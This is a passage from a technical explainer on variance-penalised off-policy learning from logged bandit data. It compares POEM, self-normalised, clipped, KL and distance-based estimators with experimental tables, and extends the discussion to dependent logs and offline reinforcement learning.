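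When both methods trained on small batches instead, the penalty's advantage ranged from 2% on Yeast to 25% on Scene. However, weighted ERM had 1.519 wrong labels on Scene with small batches and 1.193 with the full log, so the choice of optimiser mattered more on that dataset than the penalty did in the table. Neither objective is convex, and both optimisers find only local minima.

The penalty also made training slower. On TMC, a small-batch training run took 276 seconds with POEM and 49 with weighted ERM, and the full-log version of POEM took 950 seconds.

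Swaminathan and Joachims then made the Reuters logging policy less and less random. POEM kept outperforming the logging policy as long as some randomness remained. When the logging policy was almost deterministic, POEM only did as well as always taking that policy's most likely action. If the logging policy never takes an action, collecting more of its logs can't show whether that action is good.

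### Adding a constant to the losses

Adding the same number to every loss doesn't change which hypothesis ordinary ERM selects, but with importance weights it can change the choice of policy. Suppose the analyst in the example minimises a loss of 1 − reward instead of −reward. B's estimated loss now depends on its failures, and the log should contain about six of them. Minimising the plain estimate now leads to wrongly choosing B about 37% of the time, up from 30%, and using SVP with λ = 1 does so about 15% of the time, up from 5%.

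The difference is larger in small samples. A log of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing no B record. With the loss 1 − reward, B's estimated loss and its variance are then both 0, so both methods pick B without any evidence. With the loss −reward, an estimate of 0 is the worst possible score, and both methods pick A. This is why Swaminathan and Joachims require losses between −1 and 0. The scaling treats every outcome that the log does not cover as the worst possible one, and they argue that no tighter upper bound is possible without further assumptions.

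Later in 2015 the same two researchers proposed a self-normalised estimate, which divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by n. For "always B" this is the average loss over the B records, so adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the estimate. In the example it ranks B first about 26% of the time, whichever scale the analyst uses. Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, explain that it is meant to counter propensity overfitting, in which a flexible policy lowers its estimated loss by giving high probability to whatever actions are in the log, good or bad.

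The self-normalised estimate is not a sum of independent terms, as London and Sandler (2018) point out in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. Proofs that need such a sum, including the proof of the empirical Bernstein bound, therefore do not apply to it directly.

Another remedy is the doubly robust estimate. It starts from a model's prediction of each reward and uses the importance weights only to correct the model's errors. If the model correctly predicts 0.4 for B, the variance per record falls from about 40 to 24. Swaminathan and Joachims note that their results also hold for this estimate, so it can be combined with the variance penalty.

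### The bias from clipping

Clipping limits the variance but biases the estimate. With M = 50 in the example, B's weight of 100 becomes 50, and its average estimated reward falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Choosing the action with the higher clipped estimate, without a variance penalty, then selects B only about 0.5% of the time, which is better than SVP with λ = 1. But if B's true reward were 0.9, its clipped estimate would settle at 0.45, and the method would choose A however long the log was.

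*Online Policy Learning via a Self-Normalized Maximal Inequality* (Girard, Bibaut and Zenati, 2025) bounds the bias from clipping. Importance weights average 1. If their variance is σ² and the losses lie between −1 and 0, clipping at M raises the expected loss by at most σ²/(M − 1). A bound four times smaller also holds, because w − M is at most (w − 1)²/(4(M − 1)) for any weight w. For B, σ² is 99, so at M = 50 the two bounds are 2.0 and 0.51, while the actual bias is 0.2.

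The bias from clipping weights at M falls like σ²/M, while the last term of Swaminathan and Joachims's bound grows like M/n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these terms balance when M is about σ√n. For B with 1,000 records, that is about 300, so its weights of 100 would need no clipping. The bias disappears in the limit if M grows with the number of records, but not if M is fixed.

Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting M to the largest logged probability divided by the smallest. In the example this makes M 99, which leaves B's estimate almost unchanged. In their experiments, they instead divided the 90th percentile of the logged probabilities by the 10th. Both percentiles are 0.99 in the example, so M would be 1. B's estimated reward could then hardly exceed 0.01, and the method would never choose B.

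### Alternatives to the sample variance

POEM passes through the whole log after every round of training, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets and neural networks. In 2018, Wu and Wang proposed a variational method that avoids this pass. It penalises an estimate of the divergence between the new policy and the logging policy, which it can compute from small batches.

London and Sandler reach a similar penalty through a PAC-Bayes bound. They take the logging policy as the prior, so the complexity term measures how far the new policy is from it. For policies like POEM's, this becomes a penalty of λ‖μ − μ₀‖², where μ and μ₀ are the parameters of the new policy and the logging policy. It takes as little computation as weight decay, and it lowers the variance indirectly, because a policy close to the logging policy has importance weights close to 1. They also derive a convex version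 that uses the logarithm of the action probabilities. They acknowledge that their bound may be looser than Swaminathan and Joachims's, because it depends on the average loss, which is sometimes larger than the variance.

The experiments tested the methods on two image datasets, where the reward was 1 for choosing the right category. The table gives the average test reward over ten trials.

| | Fashion-MNIST, 10 categories | CIFAR-100, 100 categories |
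|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| Weighted ERM with weight decay | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| Distance from logging policy | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| Distance from logging policy, convex version | 0.798 | 0.614 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the differences between POEM and the distance penalties were not significant, and POEM took 25% longer than the non-convex distance method. On CIFAR-100, POEM did worse than the policy that produced the log.

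SVP's guarantee should make it unlikely that the learned policy does worse than the logging policy, because the logging policy has a low-variance estimate and belongs to the class of candidates. But the guarantee applies to the policy with the lowest objective, whereas POEM searches for a local minimum. The search started from a policy that chose uniformly among 100 categories. The distance penalty pulls the search towards the logging policy, so the penalty's advantage may come from easier optimisation as much as from better statistics.

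The distance penalty did worse than weight decay when the logging policy was worse than random choice. It does not require knowing the logging policy μ₀, since a version that estimated μ₀ from the logged actions had almost the same rewards.

Faury and colleagues use a robust objective based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the chi-square distance that corresponds to SVP. This objective considers only reweightings of the logged records. The worst-case weight of record i is then proportional to exp(uᵢ/γ), where γ is approximately √(Vₙ/(2ε)) and ε is the permitted divergence. These weights are always positive, so a success can never count against an action, as it can under SVP.

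They repeated the 2015 experiments with twenty runs each, using the original code.

| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ERM | 1.163 | 4.658 | 2.776 | 0.930 |
| POEM | 1.157 | 4.535 | 2.191 | 0.918 |
| Kullback–Leibler, fixed γ | 1.146 | 4.604 | 2.136 | 0.922 |
| Kullback–Leibler, γ updated in training | 1.128 | 4.553 | 2.126 | 0.783 |

POEM's gains over weighted ERM were again small on three datasets, but 21% on TMC. The version that updates γ beat POEM on three of the four datasets, by 15% on Reuters and about 3% on the other two. On Yeast and Scene, the methods became indistinguishable as the log grew to 256 passes through the training data, as the theory predicts.

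### Logs from a policy that keeps changing

The bounds so far require independent records, but many systems update their policy while they collect data, so the probability of each action depends on earlier outcomes. Girard and colleagues extend SVP to such data. For classes with a fixed number of parameters, they prove that the excess risk is of order σ(f*)/√n + 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where σ(f*) is the standard deviation of the best predictor's loss. This matches Maurer and Pontil's guarantee without requiring independence.

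They also repeated Maurer and Pontil's simulation of 500 predictors, but with dependent samples. Each predictor's loss tended to repeat its previous value, and the correlation between successive losses ranged from 0 to 0.9 across predictors. They compared ERM with SVP at λ = 2.5 on samples of 50 to 500, with 1,000 trials. SVP had consistently lower excess risk.

This version of SVP divides the variance by an effective sample size, n(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the estimated correlation. With 500 examples and a correlation of 0.9, the effective size is 26, so the penalty is 4.4 times as large as ordinary SVP's. The comparison does not include SVP without the correction, so it cannot separate the benefit of the correction from that of the variance penalty.

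The theorem also does not cover the experiment, which measures long-run risk. The theorem concerns the average expected loss given the past, and in the simulation this loss differs from the long-run risk because each loss helps to predict the next. The design of the independent simulation favoured SVP, and the dependent simulation keeps the main features of that design.

The theorem fits logged decisions better. If the system records the probability of each action when it takes it, the weighted loss of a fixed policy has the same expected value in every round, whatever happened before. Girard and colleagues use this property to analyse a system that repeatedly retrains on its whole log and deploys the result. They assume, in a condition similar to the Bernstein condition, that the variance of the best policy's importance weights under the deployed policy is at most a constant times the deployed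 policy's excess risk to the power β. As the deployed policy improves, it takes the best policy's actions more often, so the next estimate is less noisy.

For classes with a fixed number of parameters, the total excess risk over T rounds then grows like T^((1−β)/(2−β)), up to logarithmic factors. The rate is √T for β = 0, T^(1/3) for β = 1/2, and only a power of ln T for β = 1.

In their experiments, this method did better than an earlier sequential method that learns only from the latest batch. On a synthetic task with three actions and five features, the average loss was 0.230 for the new method, 0.534 for the earlier one and 0.302 for repeated use of Swaminathan and Joachims's method. On a pricing task, the new method and Swaminathan and Joachims's were nearly tied, at −5.419 and −5.422. All three methods penalise variance, so these results measure the benefit of reusing old data rather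 than that of the penalty.

Girard and colleagues later compared a related pessimistic method with four standard algorithms for online learning on 100 public classification datasets, with up to 5,000 rounds each. The table shows how many datasets had a significant difference.

| Compared with | Pessimistic method better | Pessimistic method worse |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 43 | 33 |
| Cover-nu | 30 | 34 |
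| Bag-greedy | 25 | 20 |
| RegCB, optimistic version | 57 | 4 |

The greedy algorithm takes the action that currently looks best, so it is the closest of the four to ERM. The pessimistic method beat the greedy algorithm on more datasets than it lost on, but not by a wide margin.

### Pessimism and the best possible rates

Choosing the policy with the best conservative estimate is called pessimism, and SVP is one form of it. Pessimism's guarantee, like SVP's, depends only on the noise in the best policy's estimate, whereas noise in any policy's estimate can lead the plain method to choose a worse policy. In the example, the best policy is A, whose standard error is 0.016, but the plain method is also affected by the noise in B's estimate, whose standard error is 0.20.

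Guarantees for the plain estimate require the logging policy to give a reasonable probability to every action that any candidate policy might take. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, credit Jin and colleagues (2025) with showing that, under pessimism, only the best policy's actions need this coverage. Swaminathan and Joachims's bound does not achieve this because its last term contains the limit M, which applies to all policies at once. Jin and colleagues removed this limitation with a generalised empirical Bernstein inequality that allows unbounded weights.

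Wan and colleagues extend the result from the average reward to other criteria, such as the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, or the mean combined with the variance. They estimate the whole distribution of rewards under each policy. In contexts where the logging policy never takes the action of the policy being evaluated, they can assume the worst outcome, which keeps the estimate finite. Their method's excess risk is of order 1/√n if the log covers the best policy's actions, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. If the criterion includes the variance of rewards, the method penalises variable rewards however large the log is, and also penalises policies with little data, by an amount that shrinks as the log grows.

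A learner can reach the optimal 1/√n rate without measuring the variance of the rewards. If the logging policy takes the best policy's action with probability at least p, the weighted loss has a variance of at most 1/p, so a penalty of order 1/√(pn), computed from the logged probabilities alone, is enough. The sample variance helps only when the variance of the best policy's weighted losses is far below 1/p, as in Maurer and Pontil's zero-variance case. This is rare with importance weights, because the weights themselves vary unless the best policy is close to the logging policy.

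### Long sequences of decisions

In offline reinforcement learning, the log contains sequences of decisions in which each action affects later situations. Here the variance term does change the best achievable rate.

Suppose each sequence has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. A standard method scores an action by estimating the average future reward of the situations it leads to. This average lies between 0 and H. A pessimistic method subtracts a penalty at each step. If the log has m records of each relevant action at each step, a Hoeffding-style penalty is of order H/√m. Over H steps these penalties add up to H²/√m, so an accuracy of ε requires m to be about H⁴/ε².

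A Bernstein-style penalty is of order σₕ/√m, where σₕ is the standard deviation of the future reward at step h. The future reward cannot vary a great deal at every step, because by the law of total variance the step-by-step variances sum on average to at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most H²/4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the standard deviations then sum to at most √H · H/2. The total penalty is therefore of order H^(3/2)/√m, and the number of records needed falls to about H³/ε², which is a hundred times fewer for sequences of 100 steps.

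Gen Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that a method with Bernstein-style penalties needs the fewest records possible, up to logarithmic factors. It needs fewer records than a method with Hoeffding penalties even when the problem does not have low variance, because the limit on total variance holds for every problem with a sequence of decisions. With a single decision, there is only one variance to bound, so the Bernstein-style penalty is no smaller than Hoeffding's in the worst case.
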